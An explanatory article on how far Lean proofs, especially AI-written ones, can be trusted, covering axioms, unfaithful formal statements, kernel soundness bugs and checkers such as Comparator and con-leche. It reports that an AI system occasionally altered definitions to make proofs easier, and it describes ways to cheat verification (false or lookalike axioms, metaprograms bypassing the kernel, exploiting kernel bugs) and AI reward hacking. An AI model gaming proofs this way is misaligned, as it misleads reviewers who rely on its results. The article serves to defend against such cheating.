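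Lean 4.29 changed the scheme. The tactic now runs the calculation itself and, if the result is true, adds an axiom stating only that result. In an example from *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), a proof's axiom list used to include the two general axioms and now includes `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. The name contains the theorem, the marker `_native` and the tactic, and clicking it in the editor leads to the place that added the axiom. The tactic here, `bv_decide`, proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. An outside solver produces a certificate and compiled Lean code checks it, so readers have to trust the checking code but not the solver. Lean 4.35 removed the old machinery.

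Readers can see from the new list which calculations to repeat by other means, but each entry is still an assumption, and a wrong result would add a false axiom. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, an online service that compares a proof with a given statement, rejects these axioms by default. Users can allow those whose names match a pattern, but Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code, because a dishonest author could give a false axiom a matching name.

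### Declared axioms and hypotheses

In conversation and in papers, "axiom" can refer to four things that Lean handles differently.

| What people call an axiom | Example | Where it goes in Lean | Does `#print axioms` list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principle of Lean's own logic | `propext` | Built in | Yes, if the proof uses it |
| A statement an author declares | `cost_nonneg`, below | A line starting with `axiom` | Yes, if the proof uses it |
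| A postulate of a theory | Preferences are transitive | A hypothesis, or part of a definition | No |
| A published result that nobody has formalised | A lemma cited from another paper | A declared axiom or a hypothesis | Only if declared |

Declaring an axiom takes one line, and a small slip in that line can be disastrous. Here an author wants to assume that costs are never negative (the listings here are uncompiled):

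```lean
axiom cost_nonneg : ∀ c : Int, 0 ≤ c
theorem oops : False := absurd (cost_nonneg (-1)) (by decide)
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := oops.elim
```

The first line doesn't restrict `c` to costs, so the axiom covers every integer. The second line applies it to −1, which gives 0 ≤ −1. `decide` refutes this, and the result is a proof of `False`. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the third line could also have proved that a debate protocol always leads to the right answer. The same method works in any file that imports this one.

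The axiom affects only theorems whose proofs use it, and `#print axioms` will list it for any of those. Still, the danger is greater when a program writes the proofs. A person would probably notice the absurd step, but an automated search for any proof the kernel accepts could return one that relies on it.

Now suppose the author writes the same mistaken assumption as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem two_eq_five_if (h : ∀ c : Int, 0 ≤ c) : 2 = 5 :=
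  absurd (h (-1)) (by decide)
```

Lean accepts this theorem too, and the theorem is true. Anyone who could prove that no integer is negative could use it to prove `2 = 5`. Nobody can prove that, so `2 = 5` remains unproved. Logicians call a theorem vacuous when it is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Such a theorem is worthless, but it can't be used to prove anything false, so the rest of the file is unaffected.

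Some inconsistent axioms look more reasonable than `cost_nonneg`. The manual discusses one that is an accepted principle in some programming languages. It says that if a function works on lists of any type, as list reversal does, then applying it and then changing every element gives the same result as changing the elements first. In Lean, however, excluded middle lets an author define a function that empties any list of natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone. If a one-element list has another type and the change turns its element into the number 42, then changing the element before applying the function gives the empty list, while changing it afterwards gives a list containing 42. The principle would make these two lists equal, so adding it as an axiom makes Lean inconsistent.

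The postulates of a theory should be stated as hypotheses of a theorem rather than declared as axioms in Lean. For example, economists call it an axiom of rational choice that preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Declared as a Lean axiom about all preference relations, this would be false, because one can define a relation that ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. As a hypothesis, it limits the theorem to agents whose preferences are transitive, and someone can then prove that a particular agent does or doesn't qualify. The utility axioms of decision theory can be stated as hypotheses in the same way.

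### Results that a paper only cites

Most research papers use theorems from earlier papers, and formalising all of those can take far longer than formalising the new argument. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, and compares it with two other 2026 systems, MerLean for papers on quantum computation and Theo for papers on theoretical computer science and discrete mathematics. By She and Wang's account, MerLean and Theo both admit cited results as axioms. KAPPA instead writes each cited result as a named proposition and makes it a hypothesis of every theorem that uses it.

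A proof of the bound for quantilizers can assume Carey's lemma as an axiom or as a hypothesis. If the lemma is an axiom, the theorem can state the bound without conditions, and readers learn of the dependence only by running `#print axioms` and then looking up what the listed axiom states. If the lemma is a hypothesis, the theorem begins "if Carey's lemma holds", and the lemma doesn't appear in the list of axioms.

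Suppose the author forgets to require that q is positive when copying the lemma, and has defined the quantilizer at q = 0 to be the pure maximiser. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, so at q = 0 the lemma limits the probability of every action to 0. This contradicts the fact that the maximiser's probabilities add up to 1. As an axiom, the faulty lemma would make every statement provable, as `cost_nonneg` does. The final theorem would be vacuous if the lemma were a hypothesis instead, and no one could apply it even to a 0.1-quantilizer until someone corrected the lemma.

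Under either convention, a person has to compare the formal version of the cited result with the original, and has to believe the original. A reader who has done this for every listed axiom and found them all true can conclude as much from a MerLean or Theo proof as from a KAPPA one. The axiom convention is also more convenient for authors, since a hypothesis has to be passed through every theorem that depends on it. But the hypothesis convention seems safer for AI-written proofs, because it limits the damage from a mistake and allows a simple automatic test that rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. Without that test, a proof can pass by assuming something false. For example, Axiom Math's service has an option, off by default, that lets a proof use axioms declared in the problem statement. An example in its documentation declares 1 = 2 as an axiom and asks for a proof of 1 = 2, and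 a one-word proof passes when the option is on.

KAPPA gives each result in a paper one of four verdicts: verified unconditionally, verified conditionally, issue recorded, or unfinished. The unconditional verdict requires that the proof use only the three standard axioms, contain no `sorry` at any depth and have no outside results among its hypotheses. For a conditional verdict, KAPPA lists each outside result, the step that uses it and a label for its source. The labels are useful because some outside results are more doubtful than others. An outside result may be a published lemma that the paper cites, a fact it asserts without proof, or one it uses without stating. It may also be a standard fact that Mathlib lacks, or an earlier result of the same paper that is still unproved or whose proof has a known problem. She and Wang ran KAPPA on three published papers and found errors in all of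 them.

A conditional verdict stays conditional even after a person has checked the outside results it relies on and recorded the check. Only a Lean proof of those results can remove the condition. Once someone has proved the cited lemma in Lean, that proof can replace the hypothesis, and the rest of the work doesn't have to change.

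## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

A proof with a clean axiom list and no outside results among its hypotheses still establishes only the statement in the code. Lean cannot check that statement against the paper or what its author meant, so somebody has to. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal claim. In *LeanReviewBench*, a collection of statements from real Lean projects, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) accept any equivalent rewording as faithful, but not a statement that is strictly stronger or weaker than its source.

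### Five ways to miss the claim

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a wrong domain in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write it in Lean is:

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` include 0, and x = y = z = 0 is a solution. The correct version adds hypotheses that the three numbers are not 0. Anyone who tried to prove the faulty version would soon discover the mistake. Someone trying to prove that an equation does have a solution would be more likely to miss it, because the zeros could provide a one-line proof of the wrong theorem.

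Arithmetic on `ℕ` causes similar trouble. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 = 0, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *FormalRx*, a system for diagnosing errors in formal statements. An author who measures costs in natural numbers might write `baseCost - agentCost = 0` to say that an agent costs the same as the base distribution, but the equation also holds when the base distribution costs 1 and the agent costs 100.

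A formal statement can also be weaker than the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, without restrictions. According to Buzzard, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. A theorem in another OpenAI paper from the same month requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional. The Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

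An altered definition is harder to notice because the theorem's own text stays the same. The Manifund proposal reports that Claude Code occasionally altered definitions to make proofs easier. It gives no example, but this could easily happen with the quantilizer bound. The awkward part of a full formalisation is Carey's lemma, that quantilizers stay within the limit `hQ`. An AI system could instead define a quantilizer as any policy that stays within the limit, which would make Carey's lemma true by definition. The final theorem, that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the base distribution's expected cost, would read the same as before, and no `sorry` or extra axiom would appear. But nobody would have proved anything about agents that rank actions by utility, and the base distribution would now count as a 0.1-quantilizer.

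FormalSLT, a Lean library of statistical learning theory, contained a theorem that was true but vacuous for practical purposes. The theorem assumed that, in a sequence of random quantities X₁, X₂ and so on, the information available before step k already fixes the value of X_k. It also assumed that the expected value of X_k, given that information, is zero. A quantity whose value is already known equals its own expected value, so these assumptions force every X_k to be zero. The library's developers repaired the theorem by letting the value of X_k become known only after step k.

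The last possibility is to assume the conclusion. A reader would spot this at once in an openly written hypothesis, but Lean also lets authors bundle data and assumptions into a structure, as in this uncompiled example:

```lean
structure SafeAgent (A : Type*) [Fintype A] (γ c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) where
  Q : A → ℝ
  bound : ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q

theorem safe_agent_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A] (γ c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
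    (s : SafeAgent A γ c q) :
    ∑ a, s.Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q := s.bound
```

The definition of `SafeAgent` already includes the quantilizer bound as the field `bound`, and the theorem's proof that safe agents obey the bound only reads off that field. `#print axioms` would list nothing unusual, so a reader has to open the definition to see that the theorem assumes its conclusion. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, warns of the related trick of declaring variables with contradictory properties somewhere above the theorem.

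Many honest formalisations fall between this example and an unconditional theorem. In *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) formalised their main result, a theorem in geometry, with up to 17 published results as explicit hypotheses. They disclose this, and it was the only practical course because Mathlib lacks much of the geometry they needed. A reader still has to judge how much of the conclusion those hypotheses already contain.

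Qiu and colleagues classified 110 unfaithful statements from Lean projects, some of which had more than one fault. The most common fault, in 48 statements, was a wrong domain or wrong conditions. Thirty had a wrong formula or quantity, and 26 had a missing or altered conclusion. The researchers looked for statements that developers had later repaired, so the counts cover only mistakes that people noticed and don't measure how often each kind occurs.

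### OpenAI's 722 papers

The question of faithfulness became urgent on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 preprints by an internal AI model on 372 open problems. A day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

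The published counts of papers with Lean code don't agree. Leech and colleagues write that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but later in the same post gives the number of theorems with Lean code as 290. In around 38 of those 290 cases, the code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete and included whatever it had. Still, a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

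For the other 250 or so, the code may well state the right theorem, but few people have checked. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures, but wrote that people had still not done the necessary tests systematically. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that OpenAI treated the problems as solved on the day of release. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief close to an appeal to authority until a person has studied the result and tried to doubt it.

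### Definitions that nobody has read

Buzzard thinks a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with a paper quite easily. Such a reader can check the two-line Fermat example in a moment. The work grows quickly when a statement uses concepts that Mathlib lacks, because the authors then have to define those concepts themselves.

The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is an extreme case. There is no proof to check, but a formal statement proposed for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The same problem arises with a finished proof. In 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated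 library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These definitions cover all 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern and most of which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom Math's system proved it. If an author had left a group off the list or defined one wrongly, the theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. A proof is evidence against errors that make a statement false, but not against errors that make it easier to prove, such as a definition of "sporadic group" that covers groups it shouldn't. The altered definition of a quantilizer and the assumed conclusion in `SafeAgent` are both errors of the second type.

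Theorems from AI safety need far fewer new definitions than the classification does. But Mathlib doesn't define debaters, judges or quantilizers, so the most important definitions are new, and other mathematicians have not tested them by using them.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to settle the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Rute recommends "challenge files", in which a trusted person writes the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Anyone may then submit a proof, and a tool called Comparator checks that it proves exactly that theorem. This prevents an AI system from making its task easier by changing a definition in the file. Rute adds that the challenge file itself may contain a mistake.

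Formal versions of even short, simple statements often contain mistakes. ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, has 371 statements from undergraduate mathematics with formal versions. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found errors in 118 of the published Lean 4 versions, or 31.8%. Challenge files also suit famous problems best, because many people will read a formal statement of, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. Nearly every theorem in AI safety is more like an ordinary lemma in a preprint, which Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought much harder to deal with. He thought an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem was the one in the text, even with a cooperative author.

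Authors can support a definition with sanity-check lemmas, which are easy facts that should hold if the definition is right, but these catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. An obvious check for quantilizers is that a 1-quantilizer behaves exactly like the base distribution. The altered definition passes this check. With q = 1, the limit requires Q(a) ≤ γ(a) for every action, and since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, they must be equal. A better check is that a 0.1-quantilizer always takes the best action if that action alone has a base probability of 0.1 or more. Real quantilizers pass, because the best action then fills the whole top tenth, but the altered definition fails because it also allows the base distribution itself.

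An author can guard against vacuity by proving in Lean that something satisfies the hypotheses. For the quantilizer bound, an example with two actions is enough: the disaster and a harmless alternative. A policy that chooses the disaster with probability 0.1, ten times its base probability, satisfies both `hc` and `hQ` for q = 0.1. But the example has to be representative. The faulty FormalSLT theorem would have passed a test that used a sequence of zeros, which satisfies its hypotheses. A sequence of fair coin flips, worth +1 for heads and −1 for tails, would have exposed the problem, because nobody knows the result of a flip in advance.

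In larger projects, even one example can take a lot of work. The theorem that Daura Serrano and colleagues formalised concerns a family of curved spaces whose only known complete examples are the Wolf spaces. They describe vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot exclude. It could arise because the definitions of the spaces are impossible to satisfy, or because one of the assumed published results is false as written in Lean. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would rule out the first, but nobody has done so yet. Daura Serrano and colleagues give this higher priority than reducing the number of assumed results. Their code has about 500 definitions, and they estimate that 40 to 50 of them would take significant work to verify.

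They tested for the second source of vacuity with an adversarial audit. At that stage the proof relied on 48 published results. An AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, spent several hours trying to refute one of them or derive a stronger theorem than the authors believed possible. It didn't derive such a theorem, but it found that two of the results were wrong. One accurately reproduced a false statement in the literature, and the other didn't match its source. The authors corrected both, then proved most of the remaining results in Lean so that the final theorem no longer assumed them. This seems a good model for safety theorems with many hypotheses, although an audit by a single agent is weak evidence if it finds nothing.

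The choice of who writes the formal statement and who reviews it depends partly on how much work each option takes. In *EconCSLib*, a Lean library for economics and computation (Garg, 2026), a language model writes the code, Lean checks it, and people review whether the formal statements match the paper's claims, with a model's help. This takes less work than writing every statement by hand, but reviewers who start from a plausible draft may be less likely to notice what it leaves out.

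### A proposal for AI safety mathematics

The 2026 Manifund proposal would apply the stricter approach to AI safety. Its author, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, wanted to formalise definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI assistance and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Possible subjects included quantilizers, other early work from MIRI, and research by John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the non-profit LawZero.

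For each result, the author would first write a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions and the theorem, with notes on any differences from the source. A hand-written Lean file would follow the article closely and include sanity-check lemmas. AI systems would then fill in the proofs in a separate file, and Comparator would check that they had not changed the statements being proved. A sceptical reader would have to compare only the article and the hand-written Lean file, both of them short. According to the proposal, this works best when statements are short compared with their proofs.

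The author also suggested testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalisations, with and without AI assistance. This would be valuable because all of the methods above depend on human reviewers, and it is unclear how often reviewers miss a statement designed to deceive them.

The author asked for between $7,000 for two months of work and $30,000 for six months. The project's page showed no bids in late July 2026, and there is no obvious public sign of later funding or finished files. As a reason for hesitation, the author says in the proposal that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

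### How well AI systems check statements

Since careful reviewers are scarce, several groups have measured whether AI systems can check that a formal statement matches the informal one. Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 matching pairs of informal and formal statements. They had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce 28 types of error, such as a missing condition or a wrong quantifier, and trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, to find them. On 7,030 pairs held back for testing, the model was right 83% of the time about whether the two statements matched. Its F1 score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of reported mismatches that are real) with recall (the share of real mismatches that the model reports).

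That score is less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of the test pairs were mismatched and a program that always answered "mismatch" would score about 0.86. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the general-purpose models in the comparison, gave that answer almost every time and scored 0.86. FormalRx-8B was better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, since 93% of the mismatches it reported were real, but it missed 16% of the mismatches.

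Its F1 fell to 0.60 and 0.50 on two outside collections of naturally occurring errors. On the first, ConsistencyCheck, it missed about a third of the mismatches, and nearly half of its reports were false alarms. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, scored highest there, with 0.74. Mismatches are rarer in ConsistencyCheck, which lowers the scores somewhat, and Wang and colleagues caution that the other collection has some unreliable labels. Even so, a detector trained on artificial errors appears to be much worse at finding real ones. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an entry to a public challenge based on FormalRx. The entry scored 0.73 for detecting mismatches and corrected 77% of statements, but its overall score was only 0.34.

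Qiu and colleagues ran a more realistic test with newer models. They collected 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, each with the definitions needed to understand it. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% correctly, while always answering "misaligned" would have scored 56%. It missed 19% of the unfaithful statements. A longer prompt that asked for a structured comparison reduced this to 7%, but 28% of the model's warnings were then false. The longer prompt is probably better for a first screening, because a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and people reviewed mainly the doubtful cases, so the labels may contain errors that the two OpenAI models share.

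A model can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. One statement in the collection, about a cryptographic protocol, allowed number systems without subtraction, although its source did not. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the statement, but it dismissed this flaw because of a false claim about algebra and objected to something else. A developer who followed its explanation would have fixed the wrong part of the statement.

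Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, count a formal statement as faithful only if Lean accepts it and two models from different companies agree that it matches the original claim, though both models could overlook the same error. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* proposes that every reported mismatch include a small piece of evidence that Lean can check. For the faulty Fermat statement, the evidence could be the solution x = y = z = 0, which the correct version excludes. This would make false alarms much easier to dismiss, but it requires a correct formal version to compare against. Failure to find such evidence also would not show that the statement is faithful.

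## Whether the checker itself can be trusted

In *Cheating detection in Lean?* (September 2023), Baliuka posed a puzzle on Lean's forum. An "evil person" who wants a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis sends a Lean file that may be millions of lines long. A second file, only a few lines long, imports the first and states the hypothesis, and Lean accepts the proof. Baliuka asked how the sender could have cheated.

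Some of Baliuka's answers concern axioms and statements. The sender could have added an axiom, or redefined `RiemannHypothesis` to mean something easier. Others concern the software. The sender could supply a doctored copy of Mathlib or find a bug in the kernel, and Baliuka offered no remedy for the bug. One reply was that the file could run code as soon as it was imported, and that this code might interfere with the kernel's memory. Another gave an example of a false axiom named `propext`, but spelled with a Greek omicron. A program comparing the names of the axioms would catch this, but a person reading the list would probably miss it.

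AI systems now send people files like this regularly.

### Proofs that never reach the kernel

The kernel protects users from faulty tactics only if every proof goes through it. A few weeks after Baliuka's question, *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a proof can bypass the kernel. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which are programs, most commonly tactics, that Lean runs while it processes the file. Lean also keeps a record, called the environment, of the definitions and theorems it has accepted. Limperg's metaprogram wrote a "proof" of `False` straight into the environment. Lean treated it as already checked by the kernel, and `#print axioms` reported that it used no axioms.

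In the same discussion, Carneiro said this wasn't a soundness bug, because it bypasses checking and doesn't affect the logic. Carneiro prefers to think of a proof assistant as a "proof compiler", which turns the author's text into a finished low-level proof that a small, separate program can check. Within a day, another user had written a prototype that sent every theorem in a compiled file through the kernel again, and it rejected Limperg's fake proof.

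Lean's guide to validating proofs now distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, and so may its tactics, but it has no code that serves only to get around the system. As a precaution, unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious. The guide's checks become stricter from top to bottom:

| Check | What it does | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
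| Blue double check marks | Show that Lean accepted this theorem's proof | A `sorry` in an earlier lemma, a false axiom, code that avoids the kernel |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms the proof uses | Code that avoids the kernel |
| lean4checker | Sends every theorem in the compiled files to the kernel again, without running the author's metaprograms | A changed definition, a doctored compiled file, a kernel bug |
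| Comparator with external checkers | Compares the theorem with a trusted statement and checks an exported copy of the proof | A mistake in the trusted statement, a bug in every checker used |

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny tried several of these checks on seven tiny files, one honest and six deceptive. All seven built successfully. The list of axioms exposed two of the deceptive files, and replaying the proofs through the kernel exposed one more. The other three changed the meaning of a definition or a type and passed every automatic check Sonny ran, so only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

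An ordinary programming bug can also make the check marks wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that Lean's editor marked as checked. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security firm came across the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

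### How Comparator works

Lean FRO launched Comparator in June 2026, according to Lean's timeline. It was built for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, so it treats the author of a proof as a possible opponent. The user provides a challenge file. For the quantilizer bound, this file would contain the definition of a quantilizer and the theorem. The proof's author provides a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short settings file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, usually the standard three.

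Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes these steps:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which lets code read the computer's files but stops it from changing almost anything outside the project's build folder.
2. A separate program exports the result as a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms. The export is data, so nothing in it can run.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution file in the same way.
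4. It checks that every definition the theorem's statement relies on is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution to Lean's kernel. Users can also have it checked by nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

If an AI system had redefined a quantilizer as any policy that obeys `hQ`, the solution would fail at step 4. The axiom with the omicron would fail at step 5. Limperg's fake theorem would fail at step 6, because the kernel would check it there for the first time.

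Compiled Lean files go straight into the memory of any program that loads them, which a skilled attacker could exploit. lean4checker loads these files, while Comparator works from exports to avoid this risk.

The guarantee requires the user to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and not to have compiled the solution beforehand, since the solution's code could have rewritten the challenge. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must also work, and the kernel must be correct. If the user turns nanoda on, it is enough for one of the two checkers to be correct.

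Comparator can't judge answers to open-ended questions. A challenge may leave a definition blank for the solver. For example, it may ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a blank, which the solver is supposed to fill with "true" or "false". A solver could instead fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Similarly, if a challenge asked for the smallest factor that limits a quantilizer's expected cost, a solver could define the answer as "the smallest factor that works", which is correct but useless. According to the documentation, another verifier, possibly a person, must always look at such solutions.

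### The bugs of summer 2026

About a month after Comparator's release, researchers found serious bugs in the kernel. On 22 July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect Comparator. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a metaprogram could already get invalid proofs accepted by more direct means.

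Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But it exploited a bug that could be used to "prove" any statement, so it showed nothing about whether the conjecture is true.

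De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its building rules used, the translation dropped the expression supplied for that parameter, so the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

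Lean's elaborator does check that position, so ordinary source text couldn't trigger the bug. But a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator and send a definition directly to the kernel. The flawed definition also survived export, so the bug could get past Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers fixed the bug within an hour and released the fix the same day.

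nanoda didn't have this bug. It had a different one, which its maintainers had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar's proof was built so that the expression Lean's kernel failed to inspect was also one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Lean4Lean, the checker that Carneiro is verifying, had copied the faulty part of the kernel's design and so had the same bug as the kernel. The unfinished verification had not yet reached that part.

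Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against external checkers. He knows of no case where one caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted, and he compares using them to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same moment as the first. Isabelle doesn't need to store finished proofs, because it uses an older method in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

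De Moura replied that the exploit had needed separate bugs in two programs, so independent checking still worked for people who kept both up to date. Better evidence came soon after, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so this doesn't quite meet Paulson's request for a case in which a checker stopped a bad proof that people had believed.

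De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about a wider hunt for kernel bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists three more ways to prove `False`, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it also treated a and c as matched. Its equality test doesn't guarantee this, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions came before. nanoda caught the resulting exploits.
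- If the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting it. This could let someone extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so if two proofs contained the numbers 1 and 2, extracting the numbers would give 1 = 2. nanoda made the same mistake.
- Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory, and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter could overflow and start again from zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data. Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

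The second bug is the most troubling for anyone who relies on external checkers, because two separately written programs contained the same error.

All three bugs, like the Collatz bug, needed deliberately constructed input, so it would be surprising if any Mathlib theorem had depended on one. De Moura and the release notes don't mention any that did. By October, a checker that had itself been proved correct had also checked all of Mathlib.

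### Checkers with proofs of their own

The simplest response was to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing and testing them, had 36 by early December, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who works on Lean at Lean FRO, thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. Lean4Lean was supposed to become one, but it was still unfinished after years of work.

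On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a less ambitious checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Users could then trust its verdict on a particular proof without a general theorem about the checker. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Breitner abandoned it but kept a tool that rebuilds complicated inductive types from a few basic ones.

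The checker that succeeded is called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model turns each type into a set and each term into a member of its type's set. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one if the theorem holds and the program runs as written. It is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

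The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Trust in the proof also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. This is partly circular, because con-leche was created in response to doubts about that kernel. However, other checkers can check the same proof, and a kernel bug would matter only if Claude's proof happened to rely on it.

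The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but users run a compiled program. A bug in Lean's compiler, its runtime or its library for large whole numbers could still produce a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and runtimes, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. Neither proof covers the operating system or the hardware. A faulty memory chip could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, although repeating the check on another machine would almost certainly expose the error.

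Since version 4.35, Lean has included a `lake check` command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. De Moura warns that this method won't scale to the largest projects. One already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

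### Whether an AI system would exploit a bug

Much of this work responded to the fear that an AI system, asked for a difficult proof, would look for a kernel bug instead. Buzzard's post on Xena describes an extreme version of this worry, which is that passing Lean's check is little evidence that a proof is correct, because Lean has had soundness bugs and AI systems "reward hack" (find ways to score well without doing the task). Buzzard thinks that both this view and the opposite one, that anything with Lean code is definitely correct, go too far.

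By December, Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The apparent cases were "publicity stunts" that people had set up to make the agent look sneaky. Breitner follows these bugs closely, so this is some evidence that agents rarely try it unasked. But a successful exploit would look like any other accepted proof until someone ran a different checker, and few people did that until recently.

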